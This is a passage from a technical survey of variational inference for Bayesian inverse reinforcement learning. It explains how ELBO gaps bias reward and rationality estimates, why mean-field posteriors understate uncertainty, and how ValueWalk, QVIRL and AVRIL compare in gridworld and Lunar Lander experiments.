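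Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward for an action as random, as when handling a fragile object sometimes goes well and sometimes badly. The approximating distribution q(r|s,a) describes this randomness. Instead of a Boltzmann likelihood they use an energy, which is low when the expert's returns are at least as good as the learner's across the whole distribution:

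energy = ∫ max( F_E(z) − F_π(z), 0 ) dz,

where F_E(z) and F_π(z) are the probabilities that the expert's and the learner's returns are at most z. If the expert gets 0 or 10 with equal probability and the learner always gets 5, the average returns are equal but the energy is 2.5. Matching averages would miss the difference.

Wu and colleagues define the likelihood as proportional to exp(−energy), put it into the ELBO, and minimise the average energy plus the KL divergence from q to the prior. This leaves out the likelihood's normalising constant, which can depend on the reward. For a fixed policy, the negative of their loss is still a lower bound on the logarithm of the average of exp(−energy) over the prior on rewards. This average measures how well rewards drawn from the prior rank the expert above the learner, but it is not the probability of the demonstrations because it lacks the normalising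 constant.

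## Why maximising the lower bound shifts the reward estimate

At each value of the reward parameter θ, the best q leaves the smallest gap that the approximating family allows. The function of θ that variational EM maximises is therefore

ELBO(θ) = ℓ(θ) − K(θ),

where ℓ(θ) is the log marginal likelihood and K(θ) is the smallest KL divergence from any q in the family to the posterior at θ, summed over demonstrators. The economists Balke, Bonhomme and Lamadon (2026), in *Indirect Variational Inference*, describe K as a penalty on the likelihood.

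The penalty K shifts the estimate only if it varies with θ. If K is 5 nats everywhere, the ELBO is 5 nats below the log-likelihood everywhere and peaks at the same θ. If K is 5 nats at one value of θ and 1 nat at another, the second value gains 4 nats relative to the first, so it can have the higher ELBO even though it explains the demonstrations less well.

### One q for all four thermostat users

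The four thermostat settings were −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 4, and exact EM gave an estimate of 0.23 for the shared preference θ. Suppose the analyst requires all four people to have the same q(β). For a given θ, the best shared q is a gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 3/2 + D/2, where D is the average of (a−θ)² over the four settings. This gives all four settings the same weight, so the estimate of θ is their unweighted mean, 1.00.

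| | θ = 0.23 | θ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Log marginal likelihood | −7.65 | −8.52 |
| Gap with a shared q | 2.68 | 1.05 |
| ELBO | −10.33 | −9.58 |

The likelihood is 0.87 nats higher at θ = 0.23 than at θ = 1.00, but the gap is 1.62 nats larger, so the ELBO is 0.75 nats higher at θ = 1.00. The gap is larger at θ = 0.23 because the four people's posterior mean rationalities vary more there, from 0.23 to 1.33 compared with 0.33 to 1.10 at θ = 1.00, and a single q fits a more varied group less well. A shared q therefore shifts the estimate towards rewards under which the demonstrators seem equally rational.

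A much cruder approximation, replacing each person's posterior with a point mass at the most probable β, gives the right answer. A gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate r has its peak at 1/r and its mean at 2/r, so every person's weight is half of what it should be. Halving all the weights does not change a weighted average, so the estimate is 0.23 again, even though the KL divergence from a point mass to a continuous posterior is infinite. In practice the analyst drops the infinite term, which does not depend on θ, and maximises the rest, which here is half the log-likelihood plus a constant.

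The separate log-normal distributions from the previous section also gave 0.23, with a gap of 0.041 nats per person at every θ. The gap is constant because changing θ only stretches or compresses each person's gamma posterior along the β axis. A log-normal distribution can be stretched or compressed in the same way, so it fits equally well at every θ.

### Why more demonstrators do not help

In this model, the shift from 0.23 to 1.00 is an accident of sampling only four people. If the model is right, a large population errs equally often in both directions, so the plain mean also converges to the true θ. The shared q only reduces precision, so the mean needs about twice as many people as exact EM to reach the same accuracy.

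In other models the error remains however much data there is. In the two-group population, half the people choose at random (β = 0) and half have β = 4. Suppose each person makes one choice between two options whose true reward difference is 1, and the analyst knows the two levels and how common they are. As the data grow, the peak of the marginal likelihood approaches the true difference of 1. With a shared q, however, the reward affects the ELBO only through the average log-probability of everyone's choices at β = 4. The analyst in effect treats the whole population as having β = 4, although only 74.1% of choices pick the better option. The estimated difference is therefore 0.26, the log-odds of 74.1% divided by 4.

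| Nats per choice | Reward difference 1 (true) | Reward difference 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| Log marginal likelihood | −0.572 | −0.605 |
| Gap with a shared q | 0.285 | 0.026 |
| ELBO | −0.857 | −0.631 |

Observing more people multiplies every entry by the same number. With 1,000 people, the likelihood is 33 nats higher at the true value, but the ELBO is 227 nats higher at the wrong one. If everyone also faces the second type of choice, with a true difference of 2, the estimated difference for that choice is 0.27. The ratio of the estimated differences is then 1.04 to 1, which is the same error that the model with one common β made earlier. The model still has a latent β for each person, but sharing q removes the benefit.

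Westling and McCormick (2019), in *Beyond prediction*, prove the general result that, under regularity conditions, the variational estimate converges to the parameter value that maximises the expected ELBO as the number of independent observations grows. This limit, called the pseudo-true value, need not equal the true value. The sampling distribution of the estimate narrows around this limit, so with enough demonstrators, a confidence interval around a biased estimate will be narrow and exclude the true value.

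Maximising the lower bound gives a biased estimate in only one of two similar examples. Both use lifetimes of units grouped in clusters, where each cluster has a hidden failure rate. The exact posterior over that rate is a gamma distribution, which the analyst approximates with a log-normal. If the rates follow an exponential distribution with an unknown parameter, the gap between the lower bound and the log-likelihood is the same at every parameter value. The estimate then converges to the truth and is as precise as the maximum-likelihood estimate. If the rates follow a gamma distribution whose shape is also unknown, changing the shape parameter changes the form of the posterior as well as its scale. A log-normal fits a gamma distribution better when the shape parameter is high, so the gap is smaller there and the estimated shape is too high.

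The thermostat analyst would have the second problem if the shape of the prior on β were unknown. Raising that shape from 1.5 to 3 lowers the gap from 0.041 to 0.024 nats per person, so maximising the bound would overestimate the shape. Since a gamma distribution with a higher shape has less relative spread, the analyst would conclude that people differ less in rationality than they do. The log-normal family would therefore distort the estimated spread of β, although it is harmless for estimating θ.

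### How far the maximum moves

A short calculation gives the approximate size of the shift. For one parameter, let ℓ and K now stand for long-run averages per demonstrator, and let θ₀ be the true value. At the peak of the ELBO, the slopes of ℓ and K are equal. The slope of ℓ is zero at θ₀, so expanding both slopes around θ₀ gives

shift ≈ K′(θ₀) / ( ℓ″(θ₀) − K″(θ₀) ).

The denominator is the curvature of the ELBO, which is negative near a peak, so the estimate moves in the direction that reduces the penalty. Balke and colleagues derive the formula for any number of parameters and note that a given penalty causes more bias in directions where the ELBO is flatter, for instance because the data contain little information about them.

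The same expansion works for a single dataset if the maximum likelihood estimate replaces θ₀. For the thermostat data at 0.23, the shared-q penalty has a slope of −1.87 and the ELBO has a curvature of −1.98. The formula, which is accurate only for small shifts, predicts a shift of 0.94, whereas the actual shift is 0.77.

Flat directions increase the bias more than they increase sampling error. If the curvature is a hundredth as large, sampling error is ten times as large, but the same penalty slope causes about a hundred times the bias.

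The likelihood is often nearly flat in the scale of the reward, because that scale is confounded with β. If the analyst also estimates the scale of the prior on β, the likelihood becomes completely flat in this direction, and only the penalty can give the ELBO a peak. With a log-normal family there is no peak, because the family can rescale with the posterior and keep the penalty constant. But if every distribution in the family has the same standard deviation, the ELBO peaks where the posterior over β has roughly that width. The resulting estimate of the reward scale comes entirely from the choice of family.

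Ober (2022), in *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, gives a small example of a shifted scale in a regression with 12 weights. The unknown parameter is the standard deviation of the prior on the weights, which sets their typical size. A normal q with unrestricted correlations recovers the true value, 0.155, while a mean-field q gives 0.092. A plausible explanation is that the weights are independent under the prior but correlated in the posterior. A smaller prior standard deviation keeps the posterior closer to the prior, where a mean-field q fits better. A similar error in IRL would understate the strength of the demonstrators' preferences.

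### When a tighter bound gives a worse estimate

Choosing the variational family with the smallest gap can increase the bias, as Turner, Berkes and Sahani showed in *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time-series models*. A good estimate requires a gap that depends as little as possible on the parameters, and a family with a large gap may meet this requirement better than one with a small gap.

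Their model has two hidden quantities. Over two time steps, each keeps a fraction λ of its value and receives a random change. The observer sees only their sum, plus noise. This would be similar to observing a demonstrator whose attention and motivation both fluctuate, but who shows only their joint effect. In the posterior, each hidden quantity is correlated with itself over time because it drifts slowly. The two quantities are also correlated with each other at each step, because if one was higher, the other must have been lower to give the same sum.

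All the distributions are normal, so the gaps have exact formulas. The table uses these formulas (with a missing square on λ restored) to show where each ELBO peaks with unlimited data and only one unknown parameter.

| Approximating family | Gap at the true values | Estimate of λ (true 0.90) | Estimate of noise variance (true 0.43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | 1.06 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Keeps correlation over time | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1.15 |
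| Keeps correlation between the two quantities | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Point mass at the most probable values | infinite | 0.74 | 0 |

For the noise variance, mean-field has the largest finite gap but by far the smallest bias. When noise is low, the observed sum is precise and strongly correlates the two hidden quantities. A family that omits this correlation fits worst at low noise, so its estimate is too high. When noise is high, most of the information comes from the drift, and a family that omits correlation over time fits worst, so its estimate is too low. Mean-field omits both correlations, and at these parameter values the two errors almost cancel.

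This does not show that mean-field is best in general. When Turner and colleagues varied the true parameters, mean-field gave the best estimate of the noise variance over a fairly large part of the range, but not all of it. The family that keeps correlation over time always gave the best estimate of λ. Every family underestimated λ, and the errors are larger than they look, because a disturbance fades with a time constant of 9.5 steps at λ = 0.90 but 3.2 steps at the mean-field estimate.

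Mean-field also lost its advantage when λ and the noise variance were both unknown. The biases were then often very large, and different pairs of true values could lead to the same pair of estimates, so the estimates did not determine the true values. The biases grew further when all three parameters were unknown. Turner and colleagues expect the biases to be worse for longer series, because the posterior then contains more correlations that a simple family cannot represent.

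The point mass is not reliable either, even though it worked for the thermostat. In the time-series model, the hidden quantities can be chosen to fit the observations perfectly. The joint density then grows without limit as the noise variance goes to zero, just as it did when each thermostat user had their own fitted β. Averaging over a distribution of hidden values, even a badly shaped one, prevents this.

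The bias can affect what the weights mean as well as their size. Turner, Berkes and Sahani derive the mean-field penalty for a model with two hidden traits and two observed quantities in *Technical Report for Biases in Variational Learning*. Each trait moves the observed quantities in its own direction, which the analyst has to estimate. The penalty is zero when the directions are perpendicular and rises as they get closer, so the estimated directions end up too far apart. With directions of length 1, a noise variance of 0.1 and a true angle of 45 degrees, the ELBO peaks at 66 degrees. If the traits were caution and impatience, the analyst would exaggerate the difference between their effects on behaviour.

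### Simulations with many people and correlated latent variables

Balke and colleagues measured the bias in larger simulations of people's earnings. In their simplest model, log earnings are the sum of a persistent component, which keeps a fraction ρ of its value each year, and a temporary shock. They simulated 30,000 people over six years and used families of normal distributions with different restrictions as approximations.

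| Approximating family | Persistence ρ (true 0.90) | Standard deviation of temporary shocks (true 0.23) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted correlations | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Direct links between neighbouring years only | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Mean-field | 0.76 | 0.13 |

The family with links only between neighbouring years is restricted too, but the exact posterior has the same structure, so the restriction does no harm. Mean-field imposes an independence that the posterior lacks. Its penalty for each person is

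½ ln( |diag Ω| / |Ω| ),

where Ω is the inverse covariance matrix of the posterior, diag Ω keeps only its diagonal, and the bars denote determinants. With two years and a posterior correlation of 0.5, the penalty is 0.14 nats. With a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.83. The penalty does not depend on the data at all, and it increases with ρ, which is why the estimate of ρ is too low.

Allowing correlations did not prevent bias when the posterior was not normal. In a second model, the temporary shocks were occasionally very large. A parameter of 1 meant normally distributed shocks, and lower values meant more extreme ones. The true value was 0.47, but the correlated normal family gave 0.81 and mean-field gave 0.99, which implies almost no extreme shocks. Extending the series from 6 to 40 years raised the correlated family's estimate to 0.92.

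A third model is the closest to latent rationality because each person has their own level of temporary noise, just as each demonstrator has their own β. The true value of the parameter that measures how much people differ in this level was 0.29. The estimate was 0.23 with the correlated family and 0.13 with mean-field. Balke and colleagues then fitted a related model to ten years of earnings from 741 American households, where the true value is unknown. The estimates were 0.40 with the correlated family and 0.11 with mean-field. Indirect variational inference, a correction that uses simulated data, raised the correlated family's estimate to 0.58. An IRL analyst whose estimates had the same bias would treat reliable and careless demonstrators too much alike, giving the careless ones too much influence on the reward.

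### The family's gap and the encoder's gap

When an encoder produces q, the gap has two parts. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, call them the approximation gap and the amortisation gap. If q* is the best member of the family for one observation and q is what the encoder produces, then

gap = [ ln p − ELBO(q*) ] + [ ELBO(q*) − ELBO(q) ].

The first bracket is the approximation gap, which remains even if the analyst fits q separately to every observation. The second is the amortisation gap, the extra loss from using an encoder instead.

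The authors measured both in models of images, using sampling to estimate ln p and optimising q* for one image at a time. The figures are in nats per image, for a normal q with independent components:

| Images | Approximation gap | Amortisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified photographs (3-bit CIFAR) | 14.75 | 37.47 |

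On the harder images, most of the loss came from the encoder. A larger encoder lowered the amortisation gap for clothing from 4.22 to 3.09 nats. With a very simple encoder for handwritten digits, switching to a more flexible family of distributions reduced the approximation gap by 1.1 nats. It also reduced the amortisation gap by 30 nats, because the family's extra parameters helped to map images to distributions. So an improvement after such a switch does not show that the old family was too simple.

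These measurements also show why a small gap at the end of training is weak evidence that the estimate is right. In the digit model trained with independent components, the best q with independent components was 1.43 nats from the posterior, compared with 24.6 nats in a model trained with the flexible family. The first model had learned parameters for which the components of the posterior were almost independent. The approximation gap fell from 3.90 to 1.63 nats as the network that generates images grew from no hidden layers to four, so more flexible image models adapted more. A reward network with many parameters could presumably also produce posteriors that suit the family. In the thermostat example, the gap is likewise smaller at the biased estimate (1.05 nats) than at the maximum of the likelihood (2.68 nats).

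The shared q in that example is an encoder that ignores its input. Separate gamma distributions would fit all four people exactly, so the entire gap is an amortisation gap. In the earnings simulations, by contrast, Balke and colleagues found almost no difference between their encoder and separately fitted mean-field distributions. Amortisation therefore caused almost none of the gap, and a better encoder would not have corrected the estimate of ρ.

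Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, work out when an encoder can match separately fitted distributions. They show that, when q treats the latent variables as independent, such an encoder exists in general only if each observation depends only on its own latent variable and shared parameters. A model with one β per demonstrator satisfies this condition if the encoder's input includes all of that demonstrator's behaviour. The encoder must also be flexible enough, but its size need not grow with the number of demonstrators. In one of their examples, three parameters suffice for any number of observations.

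The condition fails if β drifts and the encoder reads one action at a time. Two identical actions may call for different beliefs about β because only one came during a run of mistakes. Margossian and Blei show that for hidden Markov models, in which each latent value depends on the one before, no such encoder can close the gap, even if it also reads some neighbouring observations. An analyst can avoid the problem by treating each demonstration as one observation and its whole sequence of β values as one latent variable. Balke and colleagues' encoder reads each person's complete earnings history in this way.

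### When the bias vanishes

Even a large gap biases the estimate only if it varies with the model's parameters. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Censor Dependent Variational Inference*, write that an irreducible gap keeps the maximiser of the ELBO from recovering the maximum likelihood estimate. That is too strong as a general rule, but the gap does vary in their application. They study survival times for patients, some of whom have a recorded death while others were still alive when last seen. Earlier methods used the same form of q for both groups, although a death at five years and survival beyond five years imply different things about a patient's hidden condition. Under Liu and Wang's assumptions, one q can fit both cases exactly only if the hidden condition has no effect on survival. The gap therefore biases the estimate towards models in which the condition has no effect.

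The surest way to avoid bias is to use a family that contains the exact posterior at the true parameter value θ₀. It does not have to contain the posterior anywhere else. In the long run the likelihood peaks at θ₀, so

ELBO(θ) ≤ ℓ(θ) ≤ ℓ(θ₀) = ELBO(θ₀),

and no other θ can have a higher ELBO. The bias also vanishes if the gap is the same at every θ, as with separate log-normal distributions for the thermostat users. Symmetry can have the same effect. In a large population of thermostat users, the shared-q gap varies with θ but is level at the true value, so the peak stays where it is.

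Longer demonstrations can help even when adding demonstrators does not. If each person has one fixed β, the posterior over it becomes narrower and closer to normal as the person makes more choices, so a simple q fitted to that person becomes more accurate. In the thermostat model, the log-normal gap falls from 0.041 nats with one setting per person to 0.0016 with 100, while the information about θ keeps growing. Westling and McCormick cite earlier proofs that variational estimates converge to the truth in certain models of count data when both the number of groups and the number of observations per group increase. Their own theory covers the less favourable case in which the groups stay small.

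This remedy works only if the number of latent variables stays fixed as the demonstration gets longer. If β can change at every step, each new action adds a latent value, and the gap grows along with the evidence. The 40-year earnings series had this structure, and the estimate of extreme shocks was worse than with six years of data. Longer demonstrations also do not help when people share one q. With more choices per person, the exact posteriors of careful and careless people move further apart, and no single distribution can describe both.

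## How variational posteriors over rewards differ from the true posterior

An imperfect q can still give the right point estimate, as the separate log-normal distributions did for the thermostat users. But when q is itself the result, as in a posterior over rewards, its width matters as well as its centre.

Bajgar and colleagues describe a small gridworld, a map of squares on which an agent moves one step at a time. The learner knows the reward of every square except one, and a single demonstration leaves that reward uncertain. An apprentice (an agent that acts on the inferred reward) can cut across the unknown square or go around it. If the apprentice plans with the posterior mean, cutting across has a Q-value of 8.0 and going around has 5.2, so it cuts across. If it plans with the mean minus two standard deviations, the value of cutting across falls to 2.7 and it goes around. If the standard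 deviation were a third as large, this more cautious calculation would still value cutting across at about 6.2, and the apprentice would cut across.

### Why q is usually too narrow

Variational inference minimises KL(q‖p), the average of ln(q/p) under q, where q is the approximation and p is the posterior. The logarithm is large wherever q puts probability on values that the posterior almost rules out. Values that q leaves out add nothing, because they have zero weight in the average. If q is the posterior restricted to a region that holds half of its probability, and rescaled to sum to one, the divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. It can be far larger if q puts probability where the posterior has almost none. *Variational Inference* (2016), a review for statisticians, uses this asymmetry to explain why variational inference generally understates the posterior's variance.

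A mean-field q does worst when the posterior is long and thin, and the confound between reward size and rationality produces this shape. Let x be the logarithm of the reward's size and y the logarithm of β, with independent standard normal priors. Choices depend on the product of reward size and β, so the data determine x + y, here with a standard deviation of 0.1. The posterior is a narrow ridge along which x rises as y falls. Its inverse covariance matrix has diagonal entries of 101 (1 from the prior and 100 from the data) and off-diagonal entries of 100. Inverting the matrix gives x a variance of 101/201, or a standard deviation of 0.71.

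*The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) analyses mean-field normal approximations to a normal posterior. Each variance of the best q is 1 divided by the corresponding diagonal entry of the posterior's inverse covariance matrix, and the gap equals the difference between their entropies. For the ridge, the mean-field variance is 1/101, so the standard deviation is 0.10, and the gap is ½ ln(101²/201) = 1.96 nats. The true posterior's 90% interval for the reward's size allows a factor of 3.2 either way. The mean-field interval allows a factor of 1.18 and contains only 18% of the true posterior probability.

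The mean-field figure of 0.10 is the standard deviation x would have if the analyst knew β exactly. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, list this as a general property of normal posteriors, for which the mean-field variance of each unknown equals its variance given all the others. An analyst who infers reward and rationality together with a mean-field q therefore reports as much certainty about the reward as if the rationality were already known.

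Widening q by hand does not solve the problem. A mean-field q with the correct standard deviations of 0.71 covers seven times the posterior's area, and its gap is 47.8 nats. A q with the correct area has standard deviations of 0.27. Margossian and colleagues prove that if the unknowns are correlated, no q that treats them as independent can match both the individual variances and the overall volume. Minimising KL(p‖q) instead would give the correct 0.71, but it requires averages over the true posterior, which the analyst cannot compute.

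Testing the model's predictions on similar choices would not reveal the error. These choices depend on x + y, for which the mean-field standard deviation is 0.14 and the true one is 0.10, so q slightly overstates the uncertainty in the only quantity such a test can measure. *Variational Inference* likewise cites several empirical studies in which the understated variance did not harm predictions. But the error matters when someone adds the learned reward to other rewards.

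### Small gaps and the spread of rationality

So far the prior on log rationality has had a standard deviation of 1. A smaller value means that the analyst expects people to be more alike. The effect on the ridge is as follows:

| Prior standard deviation of log rationality | True standard deviation of log reward size | Mean-field standard deviation | Gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 1.96 |
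| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

The mean-field posterior has the same width in every row because it does not account for uncertainty about rationality. The gap between the ELBO and the log likelihood shrinks as the prior over rationality narrows, so learning the spread of rationality by maximising the ELBO biases the estimate towards equally rational demonstrators.

This pull can outweigh the likelihood. Suppose there are many demonstrators, each with their own reward size and β, and the true spread of log rationality is 1. Moving from a spread of 0 to a spread of 1 raises the log-likelihood by 0.15 nats per demonstrator, but it raises the gap between the log-likelihood and the ELBO by 1.96 nats, and the ELBO peaks at exactly 0. If all the demonstrators share one reward size, the pull fades as their number grows, because the total gap at a spread of 1 never exceeds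 2.31 nats.

The standard deviation of the shared reward size is still wrong, however. With ten demonstrators, it is 0.30 under the true posterior and 0.03 under the mean-field approximation, a larger relative error than with one demonstrator. The gap per demonstrator has fallen from 1.96 to 0.23 nats, so a small average gap does not guarantee correct standard deviations.

Margossian and Saul prove a similar result for unknowns that all have the same correlation with one another. With 100 unknowns and a correlation of 0.9, their formulas give a gap of only 0.03 nats per unknown, even though every variance is too small by a factor of almost ten. The rule that every variance is too small holds exactly only for normal posteriors. In their non-normal examples, mean-field q understated the variances on average but not in every case.

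### Keeping one explanation and dropping another

A posterior can also have several peaks, or modes. The fourth thermostat user, who chose a setting of 4, might be careless with ordinary wishes or careful with unusual ones. Suppose the posterior gives these explanations probabilities of 60% and 40%, and gives the other two combinations zero. A mean-field q treats carelessness and unusual wishes as independent, so if it gives both explanations positive probability, it also gives positive probability to a careful person with ordinary wishes. The posterior probability of that combination is zero, so the divergence becomes infinite. The best q therefore gives the first explanation a probability of 1, with a divergence of −ln 0.6 = 0.51 nats.

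The same thing happens to a lesser degree when the two other combinations are unlikely but possible. If they have a probability of 1% each, and the main explanations have 59% and 39%, the best q gives unusual wishes a probability of 2%, compared with 40% under the true posterior. A small change in the evidence can also reverse the answer, because q switches to the second explanation once it becomes the more probable of the two.

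Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025) prove in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference* that the best mean-field q concentrates on one mode when the modes are far enough apart along at least two coordinates. For two equally likely normal modes, their bound implies that one mode gets at most 5% of q's probability once the centres are 4.7 standard deviations apart along both coordinates. Because the theorem is about the optimum, a better optimiser would not recover the missing mode. In their numerical example, the algorithm's starting point determined which mode q concentrated on.

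A richer approximating family does not guarantee that q captures every mode. *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (2024) studies a q that is a mixture of several normal distributions, flexible enough to match the target. Gradient-based fitting could still lose a mode, because the components' means became aligned or some components' weights vanished. If q has a single mode, an analyst therefore cannot tell from q alone whether the demonstrations support only one explanation.

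### ValueWalk as a reference

To measure these errors in IRL, researchers need samples from the true posterior. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduce a sampler called ValueWalk, which makes this practical for small problems. Like QVIRL, it starts from Q-values instead of rewards, which avoids planning. It works as follows:

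1. Propose a Q-value for every state and action.
2. Compute the rewards that these Q-values imply from the Bellman equation.
3. Multiply the prior density of those rewards by the Boltzmann likelihood of the demonstrations, with a correction factor for the change from rewards to Q-values.
4. Accept or reject the proposal according to the result, and repeat.

The calculation takes little compute and is differentiable, so ValueWalk can use gradients to propose large moves that it still often accepts. On a three-by-three gridworld, its samples did not differ significantly from those of PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir's earlier random walk, for any of the nine rewards. On a grid with 144 states, ValueWalk needed 0.77 seconds per effectively independent sample, compared with 246 seconds for PolicyWalk.

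The samples also show what an approximating family would have to represent. In the small gridworld, the demonstrator walked to a goal with a reward of 10 and avoided an obstacle with a reward of −30. The posterior for the obstacle's reward was strongly skewed. The goal's reward could be positive or mildly negative, but it could be negative only if the other rewards were too, since someone may head for an exit because staying anywhere else is worse. Independent normal distributions can represent neither the skew nor this dependence.

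Bajgar and colleagues also ran AVRIL on the same demonstrations. This method, by Chan and van der Schaar, learns independent normal rewards and a single set of Q-values. For some states, its posterior was far narrower than the sampled one and was plotted on an axis with about a quarter of the range. The true rewards of both the goal and the obstacle were extremely unlikely under it. Bajgar and colleagues attribute the narrowness to the single set of Q-values, since AVRIL ties every reward to it. AVRIL also rated the obstacle no lower than most other squares. The demonstrator had never stepped on the obstacle, and the original AVRIL does not use the transition probabilities, which allowed ValueWalk to infer that the demonstrator was avoiding something. A version of AVRIL that used them corrected this second error.

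### Coverage in 100 random gridworlds

The main test of variational posteriors in IRL comes from Bajgar and colleagues, who introduced QVIRL, the method with a correlated normal distribution over Q-values. They generated 100 random eight-by-eight gridworlds and drew each state's reward from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3. Each gridworld had five demonstrations of at most five steps, so the demonstrator visited no more than 25 of the 64 states. The demonstrator chose actions with Boltzmann probabilities at β = 2, and every method received this value. Bajgar and colleagues used 5,000 ValueWalk samples per gridworld as the reference posterior.

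| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Demonstrator's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Log density at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Wasserstein distance to ValueWalk's posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Total variation distance to ValueWalk's predicted policy | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

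The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move, in units of reward, to turn one distribution into the other. The total variation distance is the share of probability that has to move between actions to make two policies equal.

AVRIL's 90% intervals missed almost half of the true rewards. QVIRL's coverage was almost exactly 90%, but coverage is a weak test here because the prior was the distribution that had generated the rewards. A method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also have covered 90%, with an average log density of about −2.52, not much below ValueWalk's −2.43. Five short demonstrations reveal little about the reward of any single state, and what they reveal is mostly about combinations of rewards. The Wasserstein distance is more informative because it compares QVIRL directly with the sampled posterior.

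The methods differ much less in the last row of the table, where QVIRL's predicted policy was 0.21 away from the reference and AVRIL's was 0.25. As expected from the ridge, a method can therefore predict actions nearly as well as another while giving a much worse account of the rewards.

AVRIL's result also depended heavily on λ, the weight of the term that keeps its rewards consistent with its Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues chose the λ that brought AVRIL closest to ValueWalk on ten separate gridworlds, which a user without a reference sampler could not do. In another three-by-three gridworld, the true posterior's standard deviations were between 40 and 64 in the states they compared. At λ = 0.1, AVRIL's posterior was essentially the prior. At 0.2, its standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine states, and at 0.5 it was below 0.001 in eight.

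The experiment does not isolate the effect of the approximating family. AVRIL's family lacks correlations between rewards, but its objective also differs from the ELBO, as *X-KD* (2026) points out. A mean-field q fitted to the true ELBO might have done better or worse. QVIRL's objective is not the ELBO either, and it penalises a wide q less, so some of QVIRL's good coverage may come from its objective rather than from the correlations.

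All of these runs treated rationality, β, as known rather than latent. This removes the ridge between reward size and rationality, along with the error that a mean-field q would make there. The results also come from QVIRL's developers, several of whom co-wrote the ValueWalk paper. They wrote the modified version of AVRIL used in the test, and although their choice of λ favoured AVRIL, an independent replication would be more informative than another comparison by the same group.

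### What the errors do to policies

Bajgar and colleagues also derived two policies from each posterior. The first maximises the return under the posterior's mean reward. The second is risk-averse and maximises the average return over the worst 10% of rewards under the method's own posterior. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy 100 under the true reward. The "worst-tenth return" is the average return over the worst 10% of rewards under ValueWalk's posterior.

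| | True return, mean-reward policy | True return, risk-averse policy | Worst-tenth return, mean-reward policy | Worst-tenth return, risk-averse policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 75.4 | 75.8 | 59.9 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | 70.8 | 66.9 | 49.0 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | −22.2 | 36.7 | −86.3 | 14.0 |

AVRIL's mean-reward policy did worse than acting at random. Its posterior means must have been wrong, because a policy's expected return depends only on the mean reward in each state. A posterior with the right means would have led to the same policy as ValueWalk's, even if its intervals had widths close to zero. Bajgar and colleagues do report that AVRIL's means were biased towards the prior. This failure differs from the one in the ridge, where the mean-field q has exactly the right centre.

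The risk-averse policies are a better test of the posteriors' widths. For ValueWalk, risk aversion raised the worst-tenth return by 2.2 points and lowered the expected return under the posterior from 112.1 to 107.7. For QVIRL, it raised the worst-tenth return by only 0.7 points and lowered the expected return from 106.4 to 89.6. QVIRL thus lost much more expected return for a smaller gain in the worst tenth, which suggests that its posterior is less accurate about unlikely combinations of bad rewards than about typical ones. Bajgar and colleagues write that risk aversion lowered the mean return of every method, but by their figures AVRIL's rose under both the true reward and ValueWalk's posterior.

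### Choosing which demonstration to ask for

In active learning, the learner picks the situation for the next demonstration. A common rule is to pick the one with the highest expected information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward. If its posterior is too narrow, the learner underestimates the gain from good questions. In the ridge example, suppose that a choice involving money could measure the log reward size to within 0.1. The true expected gain is 1.97 nats, but an analyst who relies on the mean-field posterior would expect 0.34 and might decide that the question isn't worth asking.

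Bajgar and colleagues tested this rule in the random gridworlds with up to 30 requests, each producing a five-step demonstration. QVIRL's apprentice did almost as well as ValueWalk's. AVRIL's did significantly worse and stopped improving after about ten requests. They suggest that AVRIL's uncertainty did not change enough to guide the later requests. AVRIL has no distribution over Q-values, so they had to draw rewards from its posterior and solve a planning problem for each.

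They repeated the test with QVIRL on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with continuous states. The learner started with one demonstration and chose among 100 candidate starting points, each of which led to a ten-step segment. Over ten runs, choosing by expected information gain and choosing by a rule that tries to limit the apprentice's possible losses both worked much better than choosing at random. This shows that QVIRL's uncertainty is useful for ranking starting points, but not that the amount of uncertainty is correct, because no reference posterior was available for this task.

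### Evidence from larger tasks

Sampling soon becomes too slow to use as a check on the variational posterior. On three standard control tasks, ValueWalk, a sampling method, took 2 to 19 hours, whereas AVRIL, a variational one, took one to five minutes. In these continuous settings, researchers have to judge a posterior by the actions it predicts and the policies it leads to.

AVRIL's overconfidence shows in its predictions when it has only a few demonstrations. In the ValueWalk paper, Bajgar and colleagues report that AVRIL initially gave the expert's actions on new Lunar Lander trajectories an average log probability of about −10, or a probability of about 0.005%. Guessing among the four actions would give 25%. As demonstrations were added, ValueWalk's predictions improved and became more certain, while AVRIL's tended to become less certain, which suggests that AVRIL had overfitted the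 first few.

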